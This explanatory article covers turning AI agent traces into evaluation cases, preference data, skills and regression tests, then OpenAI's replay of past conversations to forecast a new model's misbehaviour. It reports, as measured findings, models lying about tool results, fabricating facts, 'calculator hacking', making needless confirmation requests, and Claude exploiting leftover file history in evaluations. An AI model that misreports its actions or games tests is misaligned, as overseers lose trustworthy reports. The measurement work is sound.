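# Using production traces of AI agents as evaluation cases, preference data and reusable skills

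## What an agent trace records and what can be made from it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a terminal or a customer database. Each attempt at a task is a run. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries out the calls and records the run. This record, called the trace, contains the messages, tool calls, tool results, timings and errors in order.

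Agents in production, meaning those serving real users, leave traces as a by-product of ordinary work. Developers have started to turn these traces into tests for the next version of the agent, data for training the model, or written procedures for later runs to follow. Traces appeal to developers largely because they show what users actually ask for. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, compared real requests to coding agents with SWE-bench, a standard benchmark built from issues in public GitHub projects. SWE-bench is weighted heavily towards debugging, while users also ask for many other kinds of work. Its solutions are also public on the web, so they may have been in a model's training data.

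But a trace records only a single run. Evaluation cases, preference data and reusable skills each need something the harness did not record, and supplying it takes most of the work.

### A refund, as the harness records it

Take an invented online shop whose support agent can look up orders, look up the shop's policy and issue refunds. A customer writes in on 9 March, and the harness stores this trace:

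| Step | Time from start | Type of event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | User message | The customer wants a refund on order 4417, a kettle that arrived cracked. |
| 2 | 2 s | Tool call: order lookup | Result: kettle $48, delivery charge $6, delivered 5 March, no refund so far. |
| 3 | 4 s | Tool call: policy lookup | Result: within 30 days of delivery the shop refunds the price; for damaged goods it refunds the delivery charge too. |
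| 4 | 7 s | Tool call: refund | The agent requests $48 on order 4417. Result: accepted. |
| 5 | 9 s | Agent's reply | The agent tells the customer that the refund is complete. |
| 6 | 3 min | User message | The customer objects that the order cost $54. |

The agent found the right policy and then misapplied it. The customer was due $54.

Tracing tools store such a run as typed events, usually spans. Each span records one operation's type, start and end times, status and a link to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, defines types for model calls and tool executions, among others. It also defines fields for the model's name, the kind of error and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Types let a program find every refund call without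 interpreting free text. They also let developers grade old runs. Strands Agents' *Evaluating Remote Traces*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes how to fetch stored traces and score them without running the agent again. These scores apply only to the agent that produced the traces, so the next version still needs its own test.

Real traces are much larger than the refund example. In an example in OpenAI's *Tracing*, documentation for the company's agent platform, one agent and two helpers worked for 97 seconds, producing 11 model responses and 10 tool calls and using 252,468 tokens. OpenAI's tool also creates a separate trace for each turn, whereas the table above puts the whole exchange in one trace. The customer's objection at step 6 would therefore start a new trace within the same session, and a developer who exported only the first trace would miss the best clue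 that something had gone wrong.

A trace includes the text of an agent's inputs and outputs only if the settings allow it. OpenAI turns tracing on by default, and its dashboard shows the recorded inputs and outputs. OpenTelemetry recommends that tools leave out instructions, messages and replies unless the developer opts in, because the text is often sensitive, expensive to store and subject to regulation. For production, it suggests keeping the text in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the trace. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents exports nothing until the developer turns telemetry on. It then records durations, model names and tool names, but includes content only if the developer also opts in to that.

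Without its content, the refund trace would show only that three tools ran in a certain order and that none failed, so nobody could find the missing $6 in it. Databricks' *Detect and monitor issues across MLflow traces* says its software can find faults such as a support agent inventing a 30-day refund policy. Detecting this requires the text of the reply. An automatic grader may fail to detect that the content is missing. When prompt capture is off, the monitoring vendor Fiddler's grader scores the redaction placeholder, according to its *Claude Code integration* documentation.

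De-identification is a middle course that removes or replaces names, account numbers and other details that point to a person. For example, order number 4417 might become an invented number. This lowers the risk of keeping the text, but it does not show whether the customer agreed to the reuse.

### What the trace leaves out

A trace seldom shows whether the task succeeded. OpenAI's spans carry an "outcome status", but this field only records whether a step completed, failed or remained incomplete, and every step of the refund completed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. An outcome label, a judgement that the run succeeded or failed, therefore has to come from a test, a person, a model or the user. In the refund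 case, the customer's objection is implicit feedback, a judgement that developers infer from what users do next. It is weak evidence by itself, because customers also misremember prices and many who received $48 would never write back.

The trace also omits the state of outside systems beyond what the agent requested. The order lookup returned one order, so the trace does not include the customer's other orders. Coding traces omit more, because the agent reads only some of the files and installed programs around it. Shi and colleagues tried to rebuild these surroundings from 20,000 traces and ended with 129 tasks, though much of that reduction came from deliberate selection. To check a rebuilt workspace, they reran the recorded tool calls in it, and a model scored from 0 to 1 how closely each result matched the original. The mean score was 0.9175, and 82.6 percent of the workspaces met the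 standard for acceptance. These results are good, but they cover only the path the first agent took. A new agent may open a file that the first one never touched, and the contents of that file may have been inferred from context.

A trace also doesn't record what the user wanted but did not say. The customer may have needed a working kettle by Saturday and would have preferred a replacement. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses 205 simulated scenarios built around such unstated wishes. A request to delete old documents, for instance, tacitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. The best of 16 models met all the requirements in 48.3 percent of the scenarios. This figure gives little idea of how often agents miss such wishes in ordinary use, because the scenarios were deliberately hard and any that every model passed were discarded. Even a careful reader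 of the trace cannot always recover the wish afterwards, since users may not know their own preferences until the interaction brings them out (*AcCoRD*, 2026).

A trace doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and this is the hardest gap to fill. If the agent had refunded $54, the customer might have thanked it and left, or might have asked for a replacement as well. This gap matters most when the agent changes, because the new version may act differently.

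On-policy data comes from the same version of the model that the developer is training or testing, while off-policy data comes from a different version. If the shop evaluates its current agent on conversations that agent has just held, the data is on-policy. The shop usually collects traces so that it can replace the model with a better one, but once it does, those traces become off-policy.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, set out why an average over old traces gives a biased estimate of a new agent. The two agents choose different actions, so they end up in different situations. The classical correction gives each old trace a weight:

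weight = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the recorded action at step t, hₜ is everything the agent had seen and done by then, and π is the probability each agent gives to that action. The weight is the product of these ratios over all the steps, so it can grow very large. If the new agent is one and a half times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a run of 20 steps gets a weight of about 3,300, and a handful of traces then dominate the estimate. The correction also needs the old agent's probabilities, which developers often lack. If the old agent never refunded $54 in such a case, there is no trace to reweight.

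Liu and colleagues instead train a simulator of the environment, but its errors can still build up from step to step. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) estimates the value of alternative choices one turn at a time and does not claim an unbiased estimate over a long conversation.

### Four products from one trace

An evaluation case is a stored starting situation together with a way of judging what an agent does from there. The refund trace yields this one:

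The evaluation case starts with a test database containing order 4417 as it stood on 9 March (kettle $48, delivery $6, no refund), the policy text, and the customer's first message. The agent passes if the database ends with exactly one refund, of $54, on order 4417, and the reply gives that amount.

The developer had to add the expected result. The $54 figure appears in the trace only in the customer's complaint, so somebody had to check it against the policy. A grader then judges the agent's work. The grader may be a test, a person or a model, and it can be wrong. Here a few lines of code would be enough to check the database. Anthropic wants cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It prefers to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody foresaw.

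*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), by contrast, describes a tool that copies the recorded tool calls into the expected behaviour and adopts the agent's final answer as the correct one if it fits what the test's author intended. Without that condition, the shop's test would require a refund of $48. Using these recorded calls and answers made model graders more consistent.

A single pass is also weak evidence, because agents' results vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75 percent success rate has only a 42 percent chance of passing three attempts in a row.

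Some cases take less work to build because they need no test database. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts a trace just before a bad decision, gives the beginning to another model and grades only that model's next step, without carrying it out. Giving a new model the start of a recorded run is called replay. Where the trace is cut determines what the case tests. Cutting the refund trace after step 3 tests whether the model refunds the right amount, while cutting it after step 4 tests whether the model tells the customer that the delivery charge is still owed.

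Min and colleagues built 4,125 such cases from 252,557 sessions, and nine leading models passed 26.7 percent of them on average. This figure doesn't show how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose points where a deployed agent had gone wrong. Both human annotators confirmed the intended fault in 84 percent of a sample of the cases.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same situation, with a mark saying which is better:

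The preference pair has steps 1 to 3 as the situation, a refund call for $54 on order 4417 as the better action, and a refund call for $48 on the same order as the worse one.

Training on many such pairs makes responses like the better one more likely. The trace contains only the worse call. A support employee can write the better one, or the developer can rerun the model from step 3 until it produces a different one. The two should be nearly identical apart from the error being corrected. If the $54 version also came with a longer, warmer message, the model might learn to write longer, warmer messages and keep leaving out the delivery charge.

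A skill is a written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. A skill for the shop might read:

> To handle a refund request for damaged goods, look up the order and check that the shop has not already refunded it. Read the current policy. If the item arrived damaged and the policy covers delivery, add the delivery charge to the price. Issue the refund, then tell the customer the amount and what it includes.

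The skill leaves out the kettle and the $54. The developer has to generalise across runs to decide what to keep, because they cannot tell from a single trace which details will recur. *Trace2Skill* (2026) therefore analyses many traces together and merges the recurring lessons into one skill. If it edited the skill after each run instead, the result would depend on the order of the runs. Even a plausible skill may not help the agent. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compared runs with and without a skill on 49 coding tasks. Some skills improved the work, while others only used up tokens or led the agent to stop too soon.

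A fine-tuning example is a piece of input with the output that the model should learn to imitate. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that this output becomes more likely:

The input is steps 1 and 2 (the customer's request and the order record), and the target output is a call to look up the policy on damaged goods.

Imitation training adds a quality filter, because a model copies mistakes as readily as good steps. Training on the whole trace would teach the model to refund $48. A filter that discards only runs with errors would keep this trace, because no step returned an error. A stricter filter could reject the run or, as above, keep the sound step and drop the refund call and the reply. Filtering by the final result would also let some bad runs through, such as one in which the agent skipped the policy and happened to guess the correct $54.

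If a team makes all four products from the same traces, the data used to improve an agent overlaps with the data used to test it. This overlap, called leakage, inflates the score. Anthropic saw a similar problem in some internal evaluations, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of file changes left over from earlier attempts. The usual precaution is to divide the traces before anyone works on them. Min and colleagues set aside 10,000 sessions from each of their two harnesses to find out which faults occur, and built their test cases only from the rest.

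## Turning failed runs into regression tests in Microsoft Foundry

Building one test from the refund trace takes a few minutes, so a shop with thousands of conversations a day first has to choose which traces to use. Developers usually choose failed runs and turn them into regression tests, which are evaluation cases that every new version must pass so that old faults do not come back.

Microsoft documents this process in detail for Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. *Convert agent traces into evaluation datasets (preview)* explains the tool that selects the traces. *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry*, published in November 2026, covers the steps from evaluation cases to a release. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* and Sentry's *Build AI agent evals from production conversations* describe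 much the same process. All three companies sell the tools they describe, so their guides are good evidence of how the process works but only weak evidence of its effectiveness.

The developer collects traces, samples them, groups similar failures, writes the expected behaviour and chooses a grader. A person reviews the cases, the team stores them as a numbered version of a dataset, and the release system blocks any new agent that fails. Foundry automates the sampling and much of the grouping, but the customer has to supply the reviewed answers, the safe test environment and the release rules.

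### Finding the failures

Foundry's graders continuously score live runs, checking, for example, whether the tool results support the reply and whether the agent followed its instructions. When scores fall, Microsoft advises developers to rule out causes that changing the agent's wording can't fix, such as a failing payment service. A change to the grader can also shift the scores, even if the agent behaves as before.

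To build a dataset, the developer picks an agent, a date range and a maximum of between 15 and 1,000 rows. Foundry drops messages with no real content and then uses MinHash, a standard technique for spotting near-duplicates, to choose a varied sample. MinHash breaks each text into short overlapping fragments, turns every fragment into a random-looking number with a hash function h, and keeps the smallest number. For two texts with fragment sets A and B,

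P(min h(A) = min h(B)) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The chance that the two smallest numbers match equals the share of fragments that the texts have in common. With many hash functions, a program can estimate this overlap across a large collection with little computation.

But varied requests don't guarantee varied failures. Two customers may report a cracked kettle in almost the same words, yet one receives $54 and the other $48. A sampler that compares only the requests could treat them as duplicates and discard the one that should become a test.

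A more basic problem with random sampling is that it can miss rare failures. If 1 percent of runs fail, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The developer would need 299 traces for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. A sample of 100 would miss a fault that affects one run in a thousand about nine times out of ten.

It therefore makes sense to look where failures are likely. Sentry suggests sorting conversations by the number of tokens used, because struggling agents tend to use many. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which groups traces by the severity of their errors and the path the run took through the system, then draws a varied sample from the groups. This prevents one frequent fault from filling the whole test set. If no step reported an error, the method relies on the final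 outcome and the path.

Most of these filters would miss the refund trace because it was short, no tool failed, and the path was the same as in a correct refund. To find it, a person or machine has to compare the amount with the policy or notice the customer's objection. Foundry's Insights feature uses a model to read recent traces and group recurring problems, and it gives each problem a severity and links to the supporting traces. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), Insights is generally available, while the tool that proposes fixes is still in preview. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* cautions that an insight is a finding to investigate and doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right.

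For a regression set, Microsoft recommends sampling traces from a narrow time window around a known incident and from a single agent version. Otherwise, the sample mixes in behaviour from versions that may be out of date.

### Writing down the right answer

Each row of the generated dataset contains a description, the user's query and the agent's response. In a failed run that response is wrong, so a reviewer has to add the correct outcome. In its refund agent example, Microsoft records the expected status, order number, refund number and reason, and keeps the original response for reference. The kettle case would also need the amount, $54.

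The expected behaviour sometimes includes the agent's steps as well as the result. In one of Microsoft's examples, a refund request times out and the agent sends it again without checking whether the first one went through, so the customer may receive two refunds. The agent should check the refund's status before trying again, and a reviewer who wrote down only the final amount would miss this.

People also find problems that the test writers did not think of. Microsoft gives the example of Gulf Air, whose two agents for analysing airline operations went live on 9 November 2026. The airline's team generated about 10,000 candidate questions and generally ran selected ones in batches of 100. Colleagues who approached the agents differently then reported faults that the original tests had missed, and the team used these in the next round. The example mostly concerns testing before launch, with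 invented questions rather than customers' requests. Microsoft reports that the team became more confident, but does not report a measured fall in errors.

The team has to divide the finished cases into sets. Foundry's Agent Optimizer tries out new instructions, skills, tool descriptions and models on training and validation cases. Microsoft advises keeping a separate set for the release decision and putting all requests from the same incident in the same set to prevent leakage. When there are too few conversations to split, the Insights version of the tool may propose and test changes on the same failures. It reports this limitation, and Microsoft warns that such a result is not evidence of how the agent will handle unseen conversations.

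Foundry gives each dataset a version number, so a team can test the old and new agents on the same cases. The team still needs to add cases regularly. *CI/CD for AI Agents on Microsoft Foundry*, another Microsoft guide, notes that a stale dataset gives misleading passes and failures. Repeatedly choosing the best candidate on a fixed set also favours agents that happen to suit that set. After each addition, the team has to retest the old agent to keep the comparison fair.

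### How often graders are wrong

Code can grade some cases almost without error. Microsoft's sample check counts the refund requests and fails any run with more than one. It also compares the status the agent gave the customer with the one in the test ledger. A model usually grades questions about meaning, such as whether a reply explained the refund clearly.

The grading criteria should stay outside the part of the agent that the optimizer can edit. One of Foundry's built-in graders checks whether an agent followed its instructions. If the optimizer rewrites those instructions, the grader judges each candidate by a different standard.

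Even a good grader produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 2 percent of runs are bad, and a grader catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of good runs. In 1,000 runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are correct, or about 27 percent. Catching every failed run would raise that to only 29 percent, while cutting false alarms from 5 percent of good runs to 1 percent would raise it to 65 percent. If a team turned every flagged run into a test without review, most of the tests it added would come from runs that had nothing wrong with them.

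A grader that sees only an agent's final reply can miss faults in the steps that led to it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk, took correct runs and inserted one fault at a time, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 33 percent of the fault-free runs. For the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often, so it had not detected the faults.

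When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. But it was poor at checking the reply itself. Of four promises that Mohammadi added to otherwise correct replies, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. A grader with no false alarms in 100 clean runs could also still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of runs were faulty, only 55 percent of its flags would be right. For the model that saw only the reply, 9 percent of flags would be right.

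Graders are often too strict on real web tasks. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collected expert judgements of more than 1,300 runs by web agents and used them to test 12 model graders. It found that hand-written rules rejected many valid runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer graders on 292 of these runs. When a conventional model grader called a run successful, it was right 77 to 89 percent of the time, but it recognised only 35 to 65 percent of the successful runs. A team using such a grader to find failures would wrongly flag at least a third of the successful runs. Graders were good at detecting needless repetition but poor at spotting unintended side effects.

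Human labels are imperfect too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether a phone agent had succeeded and agreed on 88.4 percent of 931 runs. They settled the rest by discussion. So 88 percent agreement between a model and a person may be about as good as agreement between two people.

Or it may mean very little, because two graders who both reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

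κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*AgentLTL* (2026) compared a model's judgments of answers with an automatic check of whether the trace supported them. The two agreed on 77.6 percent of 1,917 traces, but chance alone would produce about 75 percent agreement, because the model accepted only 6.4 percent of answers and the automatic check 20.9 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09, barely above zero.

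Other studies report much higher values. In *ClawTrack* (2026), a model given a scoring guide for each task agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.851 on 200 scores, close to the 0.874 among the experts. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) found values from 0.64 to 0.86, depending on which aspect of a run the model graded. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) split tasks into small goals and reported 0.84 to 0.92, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. For the agent model it reports in most detail, the result is based on only 73 goals from 20 samples.

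The best result comes from *APEX-Agents* (2026), whose grader matched 98.5 percent of 747 human labels. The grader receives the task, the agent's output, a log of what the agent changed and one narrow criterion, but not the trace. These studies used different models and tasks, so comparing their results can't show which design is best, but they give some support for asking a grader whether order 4417 ended with one refund of $54 rather than whether the agent handled the customer well.

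### Rebuilding the world around the request

A stored request soon stops being a fair test. If the shop sends the kettle complaint of 9 March to a new agent in December, the order lookup will show the earlier refund and the 30-day limit will have passed, so an agent that correctly refuses to pay $54 would fail. Running the test against the live shop is also dangerous, because the agent's tool calls have real effects. Microsoft warns that an evaluation can change connected systems even if the team never releases the candidate, and that isolating the agent's software does not isolate the database it writes to.

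The usual remedy is a simulated environment. For the kettle case, the shop would use a stand-in for the payment service alongside its test database and reset both before every attempt. In Microsoft's process, the customer has to build this environment.

ZenML's *Transforming Agent Traces into Agent Simulations for Production Evaluation* (2026) summarises a talk in which Snorkel AI, which sells such environments, described its method. Snorkel packages each task with its instructions, a copy of the relevant data, stand-ins for outside services, a check of the final state and a reference solution that the agent can't see. A language model plays the customer. Before anyone uses the task, Snorkel confirms that the check passes with the reference solution and fails without it. This catches both impossible tasks and checks that always pass. Snorkel acknowledges that an agent could still recognise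 the simulation and exploit it. ZenML also points out that somebody has to update the environment whenever the real systems change.

How much to rebuild depends on what the agent does. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tests its own incident-investigation agent with the true cause of each past incident and an archive of the signals available at the time. An archive is enough for an agent that only reads data, but the shop's agent moves money, so its test needs a database that responds to the agent's actions.

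Combining traces can fill in parts of a system that a single run never touched. *Trace2World* (2026) rebuilt 50 apps from 1,570 traces and reconciled what different traces showed about the same app. These environments were built for training, but the same approach could supply tests. A model can also simulate the tools, as in OpenAI's replays of past conversations. Meta takes coding tests from developers' code changes.

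Faults in a simulated environment can look like agent failures. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) therefore checks every run for problems such as failed logins and missing data before scoring the answer. It also resets the environment between questions, shuffles their order and runs each one several times.

### Deciding whether to release

In Microsoft's process, the release system installs the new agent beside the old one but sends it no customers. Both agents take the held-out test. The new one must reach a minimum quality, either improve by a set amount or cost less, and pass every critical check, such as never requesting the same refund twice. A missing result also blocks the release, so a bad agent can't get through because a grader crashed.

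An agent can pass or fail a fixed threshold by chance. *CI/CD for AI Agents on Microsoft Foundry* suggests requiring agents to complete more than 95 percent of tasks before production, which means at least 96 passes on a test of 100 independent cases. An agent with a true completion rate of 93 percent would still pass this test about 16 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 96 percent would fail it about 37 percent of the time. More cases reduce both errors but cost more to run. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) proposes reducing this cost by using past traces to choose a smaller set of tests that represents the range of agents' behaviour.

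A test set built only from failures can't show how often an agent fails overall. Suppose the shop's agent fails 20 of 1,000 runs. A new version fixes 15 of those but fails 3 percent of the 980 runs that used to succeed, or about 29. It passes 75 percent of the tests built from failures, but its overall failure rate has risen from 2 percent to 3.4 percent. The release test therefore needs to include successful runs too.

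The old agent may also score above zero on these tests. An agent that fails a request one time in five will pass it on most reruns, even if nothing has changed. According to Microsoft, the Insights tool runs the unchanged agent first and credits a new version only for fixing failures that recur.

Estimating the overall rate takes a random sample of live runs, or one in which the developer knows each run's chance of selection and can weight the results. It also takes a correction for the grader's mistakes. The grader in the table flagged 6.7 percent of runs when only 2 percent were bad. If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can recover the true figure:

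true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

This is fragile. If the team believed that the false-alarm rate was 6 percent instead of 5, the same calculation would give 0.8 percent.

Teams can compare agent versions more directly on live traffic. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog now lets customers compare versions on real requests as well as on fixed datasets. Microsoft recommends sending 5 percent of new sessions to the new agent, then 25 percent, with matching sessions on the old one. The team should wait for the refunds to settle before judging the result, because an agent may report a refund as complete while the payment is still pending. If the new agent does worse, the team can send new sessions back to the old version, but the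 shop also needs a way to find and reverse the refunds the new agent has already paid out.

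## OpenAI's replay of past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

A random sample of live runs shows how often an agent fails overall, but only after customers have started using it. OpenAI tries to estimate this failure rate before release by taking a random sample of conversations that users had with an earlier model and having the unreleased model write the next reply in each. It calls this form of replay Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method and tests it on ChatGPT models.

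Replay estimates how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, unlike safety tests built from prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For example, replay forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce disallowed sexual content in about 92 of every 100,000 replies, and the observed figure was 110.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps: sample old conversations, regenerate the next reply, audit the results, estimate rates and check them after release.

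The researchers pick user messages at random from past traffic, giving each eligible message the same chance. They delete everything after the chosen message and keep the rest as an opening. The invented shop's refund conversation has two user messages, so it could supply two openings, one ending with the request for a refund and the other with the customer's objection that the order cost $54. The second opening includes the old agent's refund of $48. A new agent that would have refunded $54 still has to answer the objection, although its own customers would have had no reason to make it. The openings are therefore off-policy, because the old model helped to shape them.

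The new model then writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to the live service. The replay ends with that reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers aren't yet tracking. The researchers add any that matter to their list of categories, then freeze the grading instructions for each one. A model applies these instructions to the new replies, and the share it flags becomes the forecast.

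If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real traffic. They check whether they missed an important new kind of misbehaviour, whether they correctly forecast which known kinds would become more or less common, and how close the forecast rates were. Keeping the graders unchanged makes the forecast and observed rates comparable, although both can be too high if the graders flag harmless replies.

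### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software removed identifying details. Around 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and excludes business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise and chats with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content or unsafe responses to vulnerable users, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing tool call results.

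The team forecast how three new models would behave, each from the previous model's conversations. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then improved the replay software and registered new ones on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team later found two errors in the figures it was comparing replay with, and correcting them made the results less favourable to replay.

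In one comparison, OpenAI tested replay against Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real prompts whose results it publishes in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. It used both methods to predict whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common at each of the three launches. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven.

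The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported this result as 92 percent for replay against 54 percent for Challenging Prompts, which makes it seem more certain than 13 cases can justify. Replay's lead comes from five cases, three of which concern extremist content. Challenging Prompts had found no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no change at each launch. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, both little better than chance.

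Replay also forecasts how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is limited evidence of replay's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so repeating the previous model's rates would also produce a high correlation.

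The harder test is therefore whether replay beats the assumption that nothing will change. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of misbehaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
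| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, GPT-5.2's rate was a much better predictor of GPT-5.4's rate than the replay forecast was.

To compare the two methods over all 20 categories, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome:

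score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies checked and K is the number the grader flagged. A lower score is better. Replay scored better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If neither method were better, the difference in each category would be equally likely to favour either one, so the researchers reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination. About 66 percent of the combinations favoured replay at least as much as the real data did (a p-value of 0.66), so the test gives no evidence of an overall gain.

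This score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. Replay underestimated extremist content by a factor of 3.5, but this hardly affected the average. Its forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of 2.5, and without that category replay would have had the better score. The result therefore depends on a single category, though it would be wrong to drop a category because the forecast was poor.

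Williams and colleagues point out that replay was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But choosing categories that changed this much guarantees that the old rate is wrong by at least that factor. Replay was closer in only three of the other nine categories. A team can't tell before release which group a category will fall into, so it can't tell when to trust replay over the old rate.

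Replay did better against Challenging Prompts, which the researchers converted into rates using results from earlier models. Replay scored better in six of nine categories, and the average difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as a confirmed result because they had corrected an error after seeing the outcomes.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Calculator hacking is also their best evidence that replay can reveal new problems, because it first appeared with GPT-5.1 and they later detected it by auditing a simulated release of that model. This evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect. The audit of GPT-5.4's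 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour that replay could have missed.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations change, or because the replay software treats the model differently from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running one more replay after GPT-5.4's release.

Write r(5.4) for the observed rate of some misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The forecast is r(5.4 → 5.2), the rate when GPT-5.4 answers openings from GPT-5.2's conversations. The extra replay gives r(5.4 → 5.4), the rate when GPT-5.4 answers openings from its own conversations. The error in the forecast is then a product of two ratios:

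r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand bracket compares two sets of conversations with the same model and replay software, so it measures the effect of the shift in conversations. The right-hand bracket compares replay with live use on the same kind of traffic, so it measures the error from the replay environment. The two errors can cancel out. If the older conversations double a rate and the replay software halves it, the forecast matches the true rate despite both errors.

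The largest errors came mainly from the replay software. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the software must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they have since changed this.

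The shift in conversations was smaller, but a single model's rates still often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of this variation. The researchers had drawn openings from a long period to cover a wider range of use, but they now think the most recent conversations would have been better. Their results come from a series of fairly similar models and don't show that replay would work for a release that gave users very different tools.

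OpenAI has since found a way to check the replay environment before a release. For the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it first replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and compared the results with what the model had done originally. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. It then compared the new model's replay with the old model's replay instead of with real traffic. If the environment doubles both models' rates, the doubling cancels out, but an error that affects only the new model would remain.

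From these replays, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, would produce about 40 percent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. It judged that this increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. OpenAI tested many categories at the 10 percent significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two false positives would be unsurprising.

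OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much. The method's main advantage is that anyone with the data can compare the forecast with the outcome, but each improvement to the software can make this comparison impossible unless OpenAI keeps the old version running.

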